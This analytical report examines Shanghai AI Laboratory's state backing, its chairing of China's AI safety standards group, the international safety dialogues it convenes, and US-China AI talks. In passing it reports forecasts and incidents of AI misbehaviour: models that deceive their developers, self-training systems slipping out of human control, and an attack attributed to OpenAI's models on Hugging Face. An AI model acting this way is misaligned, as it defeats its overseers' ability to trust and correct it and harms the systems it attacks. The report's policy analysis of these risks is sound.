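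The post can also be read, less comfortably, as making the laboratory's director part of the regulator's apparatus. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration, which proposed the agent standard and wrote the rules that the companion standard has to follow. These are the group's two mandatory projects, so the group's most powerful texts carry out the regulator's programme. The Cyberspace Administration also polices online speech, and "content safety", one of the subjects of the companion standard, includes political censorship in China. A foreign researcher who helps Zhou improve a method for testing guardrails might find it in a standard that also serves censorship.

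The post also creates a conflict of interest within China. Zhou chairs the group that drafts rules for his laboratory's competitors, and those companies may be reluctant to show the laboratory their models or failures. The formal procedure limits how much he can favor his laboratory, because members see the drafts and outsiders can comment on them.

The evidence so far favors the second reading. Specific drafts show the regulator's influence, while the evidence of benefits to foreign partners is limited to a few company memberships, two translations and a proposal about recognition that has not yet led to a joint test. Zhou could change this fairly easily by having the group publish a frontier safety test in English, with its scoring rules, and inviting a foreign institute to run it on the same open model.

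## What state sponsorship lets the laboratory do

Zhou Bowen would probably not chair a national standards group if he ran a private think tank. State backing may also help the laboratory get funding, draw officials to its events and win the trust of Chinese developers. Comparing the laboratory with Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, two conveners without state backing, gives some idea of how much difference the backing makes.

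### Legal form, money and the Party

MERICS describes the laboratory as one of China's "New R&D Institutes", a policy category rather than a legal form. Under 2019 guidance from the science ministry, such institutes can register as public institutions, non-profit service organisations or companies. The registration affects how independent the laboratory can be, because a public institution answers to a government body. The laboratory is most likely a public institution, since the Shanghai government created it, but the MERICS profile does not confirm this.

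Shanghai's STCSM offers long-term funding to institutes of this type that take on "strategic tasks". Under one arrangement, it gives three to five years of stable support, which an institute can spend on anything not on a list of prohibited items ("budget plus negative list"). Under another, officials set milestones for research, commercial use of results and support for industry, and a dedicated manager tracks progress. It is unclear which arrangement applies to the laboratory. Flexible money would let it pay for a meeting with foreign scientists, although such a meeting would not count toward any of the milestones STCSM names.

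The laboratory may also be a national laboratory, the top tier of Chinese state research. STCSM reports that Shanghai has three. The city adds its own money to their central government funding, builds them permanent premises and gives them wide freedom over spending. STCSM also reports that the national laboratories have led alliances of "strategic" research bodies in several fields, including AI for science. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025), a short news item, reports that the laboratory founded a "Scientific Intelligence Strategic Technology Alliance" with more than ten other institutes in September 2025. If this is one of the alliances STCSM meant, the laboratory is probably one of the three, but STCSM does not name the laboratories in that passage.

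The size of the laboratory's budget and staff is harder to establish. MERICS credits state-backed laboratories like this one with "excellent resources and infrastructure" but gives no figures. One small sum is known, but it goes to other researchers. In April 2025 the city's science commission and the laboratory jointly invited research proposals on large models (Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). For each of the first two topics, the call offered up to two projects 500,000 yuan (roughly US$70,000) for a first phase of one year. One of these topics was models that evolve by themselves, which the laboratory's own risk framework treats with caution.

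Zhou told 范 and 江 that committees led by young researchers choose the laboratory's research directions and allocate its resources, and that a separate centre gives computing power and staff to unproven ideas without requiring a long application. If this works as he described, a scientist with an idea for a safety test could get support without asking a ministry.

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any research institute with at least three full Party members, and the laboratory surely has that many. The same rule covers private companies, so a Party branch alone would not distinguish the laboratory from Concordia AI. Public institutions usually also give their Party committee a say in senior appointments and major decisions. It is unclear who leads the laboratory's Party organisation, or whether it reviews the laboratory's foreign guests.

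范 and 江 called the laboratory part of China's national strategic scientific force, a term that Chinese leaders use for national laboratories, state research institutes, top universities and leading technology companies. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary, explained what this meant in practice when he visited on 14 July 2021, asking the laboratory to focus on national strategy, meet Shanghai's needs and compete for the "commanding heights" of technology and industry (Xinmin Evening News, 2021). The newspaper's report does not mention safety or foreign dialogue.

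Shanghai has since gained a reason to support both. On a visit in April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the city to take the lead in AI governance as well as development, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). Shanghai Observer's *After the Plenum* (2026) reports that the city's Party committee adopted a policy document on AI on 24 July 2026, a week after Xi spoke at WAIC. The laboratory helps the city carry out Xi's request by bringing famous foreign scientists to Shanghai to discuss governance.

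### Permission for an international meeting

A Chinese public institution generally needs approval from the ministry or provincial-level government above it to hold an international conference. Large or politically sensitive meetings need higher-level approval. The laboratory would probably need approval from the Shanghai government or the science ministry, which was the guiding body for its 2026 forum.

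Under a law that took effect in 2017, foreign non-profit organisations without a registered office in mainland China may run temporary activities there only with a Chinese partner. The partner obtains any approvals needed and files the plan with the police at least 15 days beforehand. It must be a state body, a public institution or a registered social organisation, so an ordinary company does not qualify. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes follow separate rules.

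If the Safe AI Forum had no registered office in China, the law would have required it to have a local partner for the Shanghai dialogue. The laboratory or the Qi Zhi Institute could have filled that role, as BAAI could have in Beijing in 2024. But IDAIS also had partners in England and Italy, where no such law applies, so the Shanghai partnership does not show that the laboratory did any paperwork.

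Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, which is not a separate legal form in China. If it is registered as a company, it could not be the official partner of a foreign non-profit. It has met foreigners in other ways. Its annual forums take place within WAIC, so the conference's approval probably covers much of what they need. For its crisis-coordination workshop in July 2025, Concordia AI had two co-hosts at Tsinghua, a public university that could have been the official partner.

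A state institute can probably get permission for a large meeting more easily than a private organisation can, because it has a superior who can approve the meeting and it can sponsor a foreign organisation. This advantage may disappear for a small seminar, since a private organisation has no superior it must ask for approval. There is no published case of officials approving a meeting for the laboratory and refusing a similar one to Concordia AI.

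### Money and venues

An institute with several years of guaranteed funding can book a hall, hire interpreters and fly in guests without first finding a donor. The best example is the laboratory's plenary at WAIC 2025, which had famous foreign guests, but it is weak evidence of what the laboratory paid for because it was part of WAIC's programme and a district government co-organised it.

In March 2026 the laboratory and the University of Hong Kong held their third joint forum, at the university's new teaching site in Shanghai. According to HKU IDS's *Hong Kong–Shanghai AI Forum 2026*, more than 26 speakers came from the United States, Japan, Hong Kong and mainland China. The forum covered AI for science, agents and education, and a few talks touched on safety. It is good evidence that the laboratory can sustain an academic exchange over several years, but weaker evidence that the laboratory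 supplies the venue, since the university provided the building.

Money is not a serious obstacle for the other conveners either. The Safe AI Forum and its predecessor have held five dialogues in three countries, and Concordia AI has run a forum at WAIC every year from 2024 to 2026. A charity can afford a closed meeting for a few dozen scientists, which costs far less than training a large model.

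Concordia AI's forum also had more foreign speakers. According to Concordia AI's published account, eleven speakers from institutions outside China took part in its 2024 forum, including Yoshua Bengio, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and Singapore's chief AI officer. In 2026, three people from institutions outside China spoke in the laboratory's safety discussion, one by video.

Long-term funding could also make the laboratory a steadier host. Zhou told 范 and 江 that China's leaders have kept to their policy of "coordinating development and safety" with rare consistency, while American parties swing back and forth and European countries disagree. But a consistent national policy does not guarantee a consistent programme. The laboratory gave safety far more time at WAIC in 2026 than in 2025, while Concordia AI, which does not depend on such a policy, devoted its forum to safety in both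 years.

The laboratory's resources probably matter more for research than for hosting events. Its tests for severe risks include agent experiments, which need skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. In March 2026 it launched a platform that schedules computing power for scientific work, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026). Test results give foreign scientists specific findings to question. Concordia AI, a smaller organisation, also produces evidence on risk through its monitoring platform, though probably with less elaborate experiments.

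### Access to officials

Chinese officials can accept an invitation from a state institute with little risk, especially when a ministry or district government has its name on the event. The clearest example is the 2025 plenary, where a vice minister and a vice mayor spoke.

Concordia AI has also attracted officials, but of lower rank. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened its 2024 forum. He referred to the Bletchley Declaration, which China and other countries signed at the British summit in 2023, and said that Shanghai would explore ways to test large models and support safety researchers. His speech was more useful to a foreign safety researcher than a vice mayor's welcome to a science session, because it covered the city's plans for safety. Rank still matters because a vice minister can take an idea to colleagues whom a municipal official would seldom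 meet.

The laboratory's advantage is less certain in arranging private talks with senior officials, which are more valuable than speeches. No source shows that it arranged Hinton's meetings in July 2025, and participants in the Beijing dialogue had similar access through BAAI. BAAI also has city backing, so state support may help, but it is not unique to the laboratory.

Li Qiang's visit to the laboratory in 2021 is weak evidence of an unusual connection, because he toured several new research institutes that morning, including Qi Zhi, where Andrew Yao briefed him. Li later became premier and opened WAIC in 2024 and 2025, but Tang Xiao'ou, the director he had talked to at the laboratory, had died by then, so any personal tie did not pass directly to Zhou.

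### A hearing in domestic policy

Ministries often ask institutes they fund to help write technical rules, because they need people who understand the technology and whom they can hold to account. Zhou's post as chair of the AI safety standards group is the clearest example. The laboratory's involvement in standards began earlier. At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, its assistant director, Qiao Yu, described its role in a Cyber Security Association of China group that was drafting a standard for evaluating the safety of generative AI. MERICS also reported that the laboratory was leading work on standards for large language models.

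A chair can decide what a group discusses next, which no foreign organisation can do. Concordia AI, a private organisation, could probably join the standards group, but it has no comparable post. It can still put foreign experts in touch with the people who write the rules. At the same 2024 forum, it seated Chris Meserole, an American industry representative from the Frontier Model Forum, with Qiao and with Wei Kai of CAICT. That was almost two years before TC260 set up the standards group, where Wei is now a vice-chair under Zhou.

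China's leaders also get scientific advice from outside the laboratory. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned at WAIC that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. His university, like the laboratory, is a state institution, so his case does not show that a private body could get the same hearing. But a foreign scientist seeking influence in Beijing could reasonably start at the university.

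Having the state's attention does not mean the laboratory uses it to promote foreign scientists' ideas. Zhou's call for mutual recognition of test results is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced him, because WAIC's action plan had already proposed such recognition. No Chinese standard has yet adopted an idea that can be traced to one of the laboratory's meetings.

### Credibility with Chinese developers

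Developers might trust a national institute because it is close to regulators and does not depend on selling a rival service. They might equally avoid it, because it competes with them and its director oversees their safety standards.

The evidence of trust is limited. The March 2026 forum invited a director of a Huawei research laboratory to speak, but speaking at a conference does not require a company to disclose anything. The joint grants give the laboratory some influence over universities and small teams in Shanghai, but 500,000 yuan would hardly affect a large developer's decisions.

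Z.AI's work on the companion to the laboratory's risk framework is the best example of cooperation from a developer, but Z.AI's partner was Concordia AI. Z.AI may well have found it easier to work with an organisation that does not build competing models. CAICT has had more success with companies than either the laboratory or Concordia AI, with 17 signing its first set of voluntary safety commitments. CAICT is also a state body, which suggests that state backing can help win developers' cooperation when the institution is not their competitor.

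### Which advantages the evidence supports

In the table, "shown" means the laboratory has used the advantage at a known event or in a known post, and conveners without state backing have not matched it. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect the advantage, but no case isolates it.

| Supposed advantage | Best evidence for the laboratory | Conveners without its backing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
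| Easier permission for international meetings | It could act as a foreign organisation's Chinese partner | Concordia AI meets within WAIC or works with a public university | Plausible |
| Money and rooms for meetings | Plenary at WAIC 2025 | Concordia AI's annual forums; the Safe AI Forum's dialogues in three countries | Unsupported |
| Computing and staff for safety tests | Tests of 18 models in 2025 and 13 in 2026 | Concordia AI tracks more than 80 models | Plausible |
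| Senior officials at public sessions | A vice minister and a vice mayor spoke in 2025 | A deputy secretary-general opened Concordia AI's 2024 forum | Shown, mainly in rank |
| Private meetings with leaders | Hinton's meetings in July 2025, which nobody credits to the laboratory | The Safe AI Forum gained similar access in Beijing through BAAI, another state-backed partner | Unsupported |
| A leading role in writing standards | Zhou chairs the AI safety group | Concordia AI can introduce foreigners to the drafters but has no such post | Shown |
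| Getting foreign scientists' ideas into Chinese rules | Zhou's proposal on mutual recognition, which WAIC's action plan had already made | No clear case | Unsupported |
| Credibility with Chinese developers | Z.AI's staff adopted the framework's lines in a companion document | Concordia AI published that document with Z.AI | Unsupported |

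## What state sponsorship prevents

Zhou Bowen runs a state-funded institute, and a state committee made him chair of its AI safety standards group, so he has good reason to be careful in public. The laboratory's position also limits what it can promise foreigners, some of whom have legal or political reasons to avoid a Chinese state body.

### Zhou's interview of July 2026

In the interview that 范 and 江 reported on 19 July 2026, Zhou gave three reasons why China's role in global AI governance was growing. He said China was strong in every part of the technology, from talent and computing power to models and applications. He also said its leaders had kept to one strategy, while American parties and European governments had not. Finally, he said Chinese researchers were combining theory with practice, which led foreign academics to take them more seriously.

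Zhou's technical remarks were less reassuring. He said that AI as a tool can attack networks but also repair their flaws, and that AI as a "cognitive subject" has limits nobody can yet predict. He compared it to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people when grown. Geoffrey Hinton had used the same image at WAIC a year earlier, so the organisers had already allowed this warning at their own conference.

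Zhou also brought up Hinton's prediction, made about ten years ago, that AI would put radiologists out of work within five years. Hinton has since admitted that he was wrong. Zhou thought Hinton had overestimated the speed of the technology and underestimated how much depends on social institutions. He concluded that governance is necessary because even leading experts misjudge such things. An official who would rather wait could instead conclude that Hinton's present warnings may be premature too.

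Zhou was thus frank about the technology but had only praise for his government. His comparison with the United States is partly fair. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, someone who worked on AI safety under President Biden recalls that the Trump administration at first dismissed the issue entirely. By 2026 the administration was negotiating about it.

But China's position has changed too. The same person remembers that Beijing's first response to American proposals for AI talks was "essentially a cold shoulder", and that it changed its mind after seeing that other countries expected the two powers to lead. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote for DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while their own models lagged. The phrase "coordinating development and safety" stayed the same throughout, but it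 is vague enough to fit either attitude, so its continued use is weak evidence of a consistent policy.

### Disagreement with the government

The laboratory is not known to have publicly opposed any government policy. Its leaders may agree with the policies, object in private, or keep quiet, and outsiders can't tell which. In the July interview, Zhou came closest to differing with the government on open models. Two days after Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open source, Zhou said that open and closed models each have value and that companies should choose according to their business. This is a difference of emphasis at most, since Xi had not told companies to open everything.

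Official language is loose enough that a scientist who wants more testing can present it as a way to carry out the policy. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology analyst at the Asia Society who attended WAIC, reports that contacts close to the regulators defined "safety" as security and control of information (Graylin, Triolo et al., *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). His co-author Paul Triolo found that the laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Both groups use the word *ānquán*, so the laboratory can direct attention to a different problem without anyone having to contradict the regulator.

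As a result, foreigners may think they have reached agreement when they haven't. The word "control" causes the same problem. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out in DigiChina that "controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She also cites an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, that seems to extend human control to preserving human judgement and power in general. When foreign scientists and Chinese officials both call for AI to stay under human control, they may mean control by different people.

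### Military AI and the state's own uses

The laboratory's safety meetings leave out two large subjects, military AI and the government's own use of AI. Neither appears among the seven areas of its risk framework, the three demands of the Shanghai Consensus, or the reported programmes of the laboratory's WAIC sessions.

State sponsorship does not fully explain the silence on military AI, because other Chinese scholars at public institutions discuss it openly. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the views of several. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wants to extend the agreement between China and the United States on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes agreed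 red lines for its use.

The laboratory's researchers study civilian models, so they may know less about military AI. They may also have a reason to avoid it. The United States cited work on AI for defence when it restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A workshop on military AI would encourage foreign guests to ask about the laboratory's own links with the Chinese armed forces.

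The state's use of AI for surveillance and censorship is harder to discuss anywhere in China. However, the scientists' dialogue that the laboratory co-hosted deals with extreme risks wherever it meets, so surveillance would have been an unusual agenda item. American officials don't always raise the subject either. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, surveillance and privacy seem not to have come up in any substantive way at the presidents' meeting in May 2026.

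But the gap does affect the laboratory's technical work. Its researchers test how well models change people's opinions and treat this as a danger when criminals or other hostile users exploit it. A propaganda office could use the same ability, and a foreign researcher who wanted to study that case would need another partner.

### No power over companies or ministries

Triolo calls the laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable institution for evaluating frontier AI. Its staff train large models, so they understand details that outsiders who only query a finished product will miss. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand early access to closed models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) or Baidu. He also found little evidence that its results automatically influence whether regulators approve a model.

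The technology analyst Kyle Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that developers in China have to register most new public models with the government and pass a set of tests before release. The tests mostly concern political and social risks, however, and the Cyberspace Administration, not the laboratory, controls the approval process. The regulator could ask the laboratory to add tests for severe risks. That would give the laboratory some of the authority it lacks, but companies would then have more reason to see it as the regulator's inspector, and foreign partners might see it the same way.

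For now, a promise by Zhou about what Chinese companies will do has little value unless the companies make it too. Graylin found that developers generally follow government rules on safety and already consider them a burden. They are unlikely to accept further limits just because a rival developer has agreed to them at a conference.

The laboratory can't commit the government either. It could offer a foreign institute useful data, methods or staff time, but it could not promise that China would report an accident, delay a release or admit an inspector.

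### The official dialogue between China and the United States

Governments can make promises of that kind, and in 2026 Beijing and Washington began to discuss some of them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials of the two countries hold talks on AI |
| Later in 2024 | The countries agree that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Donald Trump visits China, and the presidents agree to an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
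| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington, and they agree to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an alert system for serious incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | The presidents meet in Shenzhen, and China's official summary promises more cooperation on AI |

Concordia AI describes the period between the 2024 talks and May 2026 as a two-year freeze in which the two sides did not formally discuss AI risks. The laboratory's main appearances in international dialogue, in Venice, Singapore and Shanghai, all came during this freeze, when discussion of AI risks between the two sides took place largely in unofficial meetings.

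The official agenda has since widened. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September preparations were part of talks on trade and the economy. By 10 November Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

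Results are still thin. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is potentially important and covers a subject the laboratory does not address. But it is one official's account of a conversation, and "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to monitoring the system.

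### Less need for a convener, or more work

The direct channel takes over some of the work of unofficial meetings, since scientists don't need to carry a warning from Shanghai to Washington if officials can send it themselves. Nuclear command and military operations were always matters for governments.

On testing, however, officials may need more help than before. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), such talks need the backing of agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds, coordinate economic and security interests, and authorise action. Without them, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The laboratory has published evaluations and thresholds, so it could help with those, but it has no power to coordinate economic and security interests or authorise action.

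The alert system needs similar expertise. Engineers who have watched models misbehave are well placed to advise on which incidents are serious enough to report. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun called for rules on which incidents require notification and for regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Graylin heard a related proposal at WAIC. Its supporters argued that two countries with different laws can still cooperate if they share a vocabulary, a reporting format and thresholds for urgent cases. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the danger of collisions while remaining rivals.

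Experts disagree about how much officials can achieve on their own. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports how two groups rated possible subjects for government talks. Specialists in US-China relations gave only two subjects a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Participants in unofficial, or Track II, talks were more hopeful about nearly every subject. They may know of areas of agreement not reflected in official positions. They may also mistake the goodwill of the scientists they meet for that of governments, which is easy to do when the hosts are as well connected as the laboratory.

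*Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (Project Syndicate, 2024) argued that political and institutional constraints would limit official talks and that unofficial channels could achieve much more. The first claim has held up reasonably well. The second needs qualifying for a state institute, because government talks may make its staff more cautious. A scientist could freely suggest a position on testing while Beijing had none, but once Beijing has one, the same suggestion might look like a concession.

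So far nobody has reported a role for the laboratory in the official dialogue. The Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI collected in May came from Tsinghua, Fudan University and a foreign-policy think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, which the laboratory could readily supply, but it would have to wait for an invitation. If the dialogue survives, it will probably create more technical work than it takes away. Beijing will decide whether the laboratory gets that work, and could also turn to CAICT or to the regulator's own technical centres.

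### American lists

Washington restricts contact with Chinese institutions mainly through lists, the best known being the Entity List, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The closest precedent for the laboratory is BAAI, another city-backed AI institute. The bureau added BAAI to the list in March 2025, accusing it and a Beijing company of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods to support China's military modernisation, and of developing AI models and chips for defence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BAAI called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it, as Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*.

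It is unconfirmed whether the laboratory is on the Entity List or on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, known as 1260H. Anyone planning joint work with it should check both lists and recheck them later. The Pentagon added numerous companies to its list on 8 June 2026, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China statement in which the committee's chairman urged American companies and governments to cut ties with them. Even if the laboratory is not on the Entity List now, it could be added. Reuters reported in 2026 that officials had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025 but had not published the decision, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

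Shanghai AI Laboratory can be confused with institutions on the US Entity List. In January 2025 the United States added the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, a laser research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). A hurried search for "Shanghai" and "laboratory" could turn up either. The safest check is the full Chinese name, 上海人工智能实验室, together with the address.

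SenseTime is a more direct concern. The United States put the company on the Entity List in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The laboratory and SenseTime shared a leader, Tang Xiao'ou, and jointly developed the first InternLM language model in 2023. Working with a listed company does not put an institute on the list, but it gives a cautious foreign university reason to ask questions. Tang's death ended the personal tie, though the joint research remains on record. Huawei, another listed company, sent a speaker to the forum that the laboratory co-hosted in March 2026.

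American export rules do not cover published research, so anyone could still discuss a published paper with a listed institute. For BAAI, however, the licence requirement covers all items subject to the rules, which can include unpublished technical information. If the laboratory were listed, an American evaluator might need a licence to send it a confidential set of hacking exercises. A listing would therefore do the most damage to mutual recognition of test results, which Zhou has asked for.

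### Research security, chips and travel

American universities also face pressure that doesn't depend on any list. *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China, argues that Chinese institutions work under a state-directed model that is "deeply politicized" and serves military and economic priorities, a description that would fit any state institute in China. The committee's report *Fox in the Henhouse* objects to research that Pentagon-funded academics carry out with partners linked to the Chinese military. An American professor with a defence grant could reasonably decide that a paper with the laboratory's staff is not worth the questions it would raise, even if the paper is about preventing accidents.

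Computing power is another problem. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the improvement in relations. Several of Graylin's contacts in Chinese companies argued that a shortage of chips makes developers cut corners on safety. They have an interest in saying so, but testing agents uses a lot of computing power, and a company with too little will probably serve customers first.

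These grievances also take up time on the agenda. The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to take companies off its lists. A foreign scientist who comes to Shanghai to discuss deception in AI models may end up hearing about trade, which neither the visitor nor the host can influence.

Both the United States and China restrict travel by some Chinese researchers. In 2020 the United States began refusing visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it linked to China's programme of sharing civilian technology with the military. Staff of Chinese public institutions generally need official approval to travel abroad for work. The laboratory is known to have taken part in safety meetings in Italy, France and Singapore, but none in the United States.

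China also controls AI exports, and it introduced new rules in autumn 2026. Concordia AI thought these rules would not end the release of open-weight models. They could still make the laboratory more careful about sharing unpublished models or technical details. Joint tests of closed models would require that kind of sharing.

### The charge that the meetings are for show

Given these limits, sceptics can argue that the meetings are for show. In their view, a state host chooses which subjects scientists discuss, foreign guests lend it their prestige, and Chinese policy does not change.

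The objection that the host chooses the subjects applies to the laboratory's WAIC sessions, where the laboratory answers to a ministry and an organising committee. It applies much less to the July 2025 dialogue, which the Safe AI Forum hosted and which addressed models that deceive their developers, an awkward subject for a developer to host. Every convener has preferences, and Singapore's government steered its own meeting towards the adoption of AI. The sceptic's best evidence is the omission of surveillance, which a host without state backing would be freer to include.

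Foreign guests do lend prestige. After Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary, the city's English account reported the guests' praise and left out their warnings. State media have used other visitors in a similar way. In Global Times' *China-US AI meeting a good sign*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, speaking at a forum in Beijing, praised China's rapid progress towards a "comprehensive and robust framework" for AI governance. The same article also presented Chinese readers with the idea that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves. Visitors can get warnings into state media along with praise, but editors decide how much of them to print.

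Wanting prestige isn't proof of bad faith. Lu argues that a government seeking global leadership on AI has to engage with the worries of people abroad, and she leaves open whether China's shift is strategic or opportunistic. Either motive can produce public commitments that foreigners later hold China to. Graylin similarly finds sceptics of official cooperation "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives outsiders something new to verify. A joint test of a model would meet both conditions, but a signed statement mostly fails the second because outsiders can't inspect a consensus.

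### Whether Chinese policy has changed

Official statements on AI risk have changed, so the claim that policy stays the same is wrong if it covers what officials say. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found China talking more concretely about catastrophic risk while investing heavily in AI. In January 2026 Xi mentioned loss of control at a Politburo study session, in a discussion of future technologies in general, and in July he spoke publicly of losing control of AI. Chan reports that a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration has since warned of "extreme loss of control". TC260's guidance of September 2026 discusses deceptive models at length.

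Binding law has changed much less, and the rules for frontier models are almost the same as before. According to Concordia AI, the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in late 2025 but no new legal requirements, and an official guideline on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. Lu describes China's current demands on foundation models as modest.

It is harder to tell whether the scientists' meetings had anything to do with the change in language. Chan attributes the change largely to security problems with the OpenClaw agent program, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. These explain the late-summer warnings well, but Anthropic announced Mythos in April and the Hugging Face attack came in July, so neither explains what Xi told the Politburo in January. By then, Chinese scientists had been publishing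 warnings for years, some of them through the dialogues. The meetings may have helped give officials a vocabulary for later events, but Lu's explanation, that Chinese models were catching up, fits the dates equally well.

### Different fears in Beijing

Another objection is that the laboratory's meetings address the wrong worry. Chan argues that Chinese leaders fear AI mainly as a political and social danger. They worry about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that give forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on AI companions, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Limited computing power also makes them think that runaway self-improvement is far off. Graylin heard much the same from his contacts and concluded that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in Beijing, while cooperation against criminals and terrorists has better prospects.

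Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He thought that Chinese ideas about safety had changed greatly since 2025, and he repeated a leading safety researcher's remark that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". The two accounts are largely compatible, because Graylin was describing regulators and commercial developers, while Triolo was mostly describing safety institutions, including the laboratory. Graylin agreed that loss of control was gaining attention in some of those institutions. A foreign visitor who meets only Zhou and his colleagues will therefore be too optimistic about Chinese officials.

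*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) replies to the sceptics with warnings from Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Yao predicted that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. All three are prominent and have access to officials, but they are scientists and scholars, so their fears don't prove that officials share them.

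Chinese officials doubt the scientists' fear of losing control of AI, which gives the laboratory a reason to hold meetings on the subject, provided that officials hear the results. The London dialogue focused on misuse, which is closer to what Beijing already worries about and to the area where Graylin expects cooperation to be easiest.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further than the other critics. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he asserts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. He is writing about governments, and a scientific meeting doesn't require either side to trust the other's negotiators. His advice would still affect the laboratory, because more pressure would leave it with fewer chips for its tests and make its American guests more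 hesitant. Tsinghua CISS, where Sun and Xiao work, observes that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue while trusting each other less.
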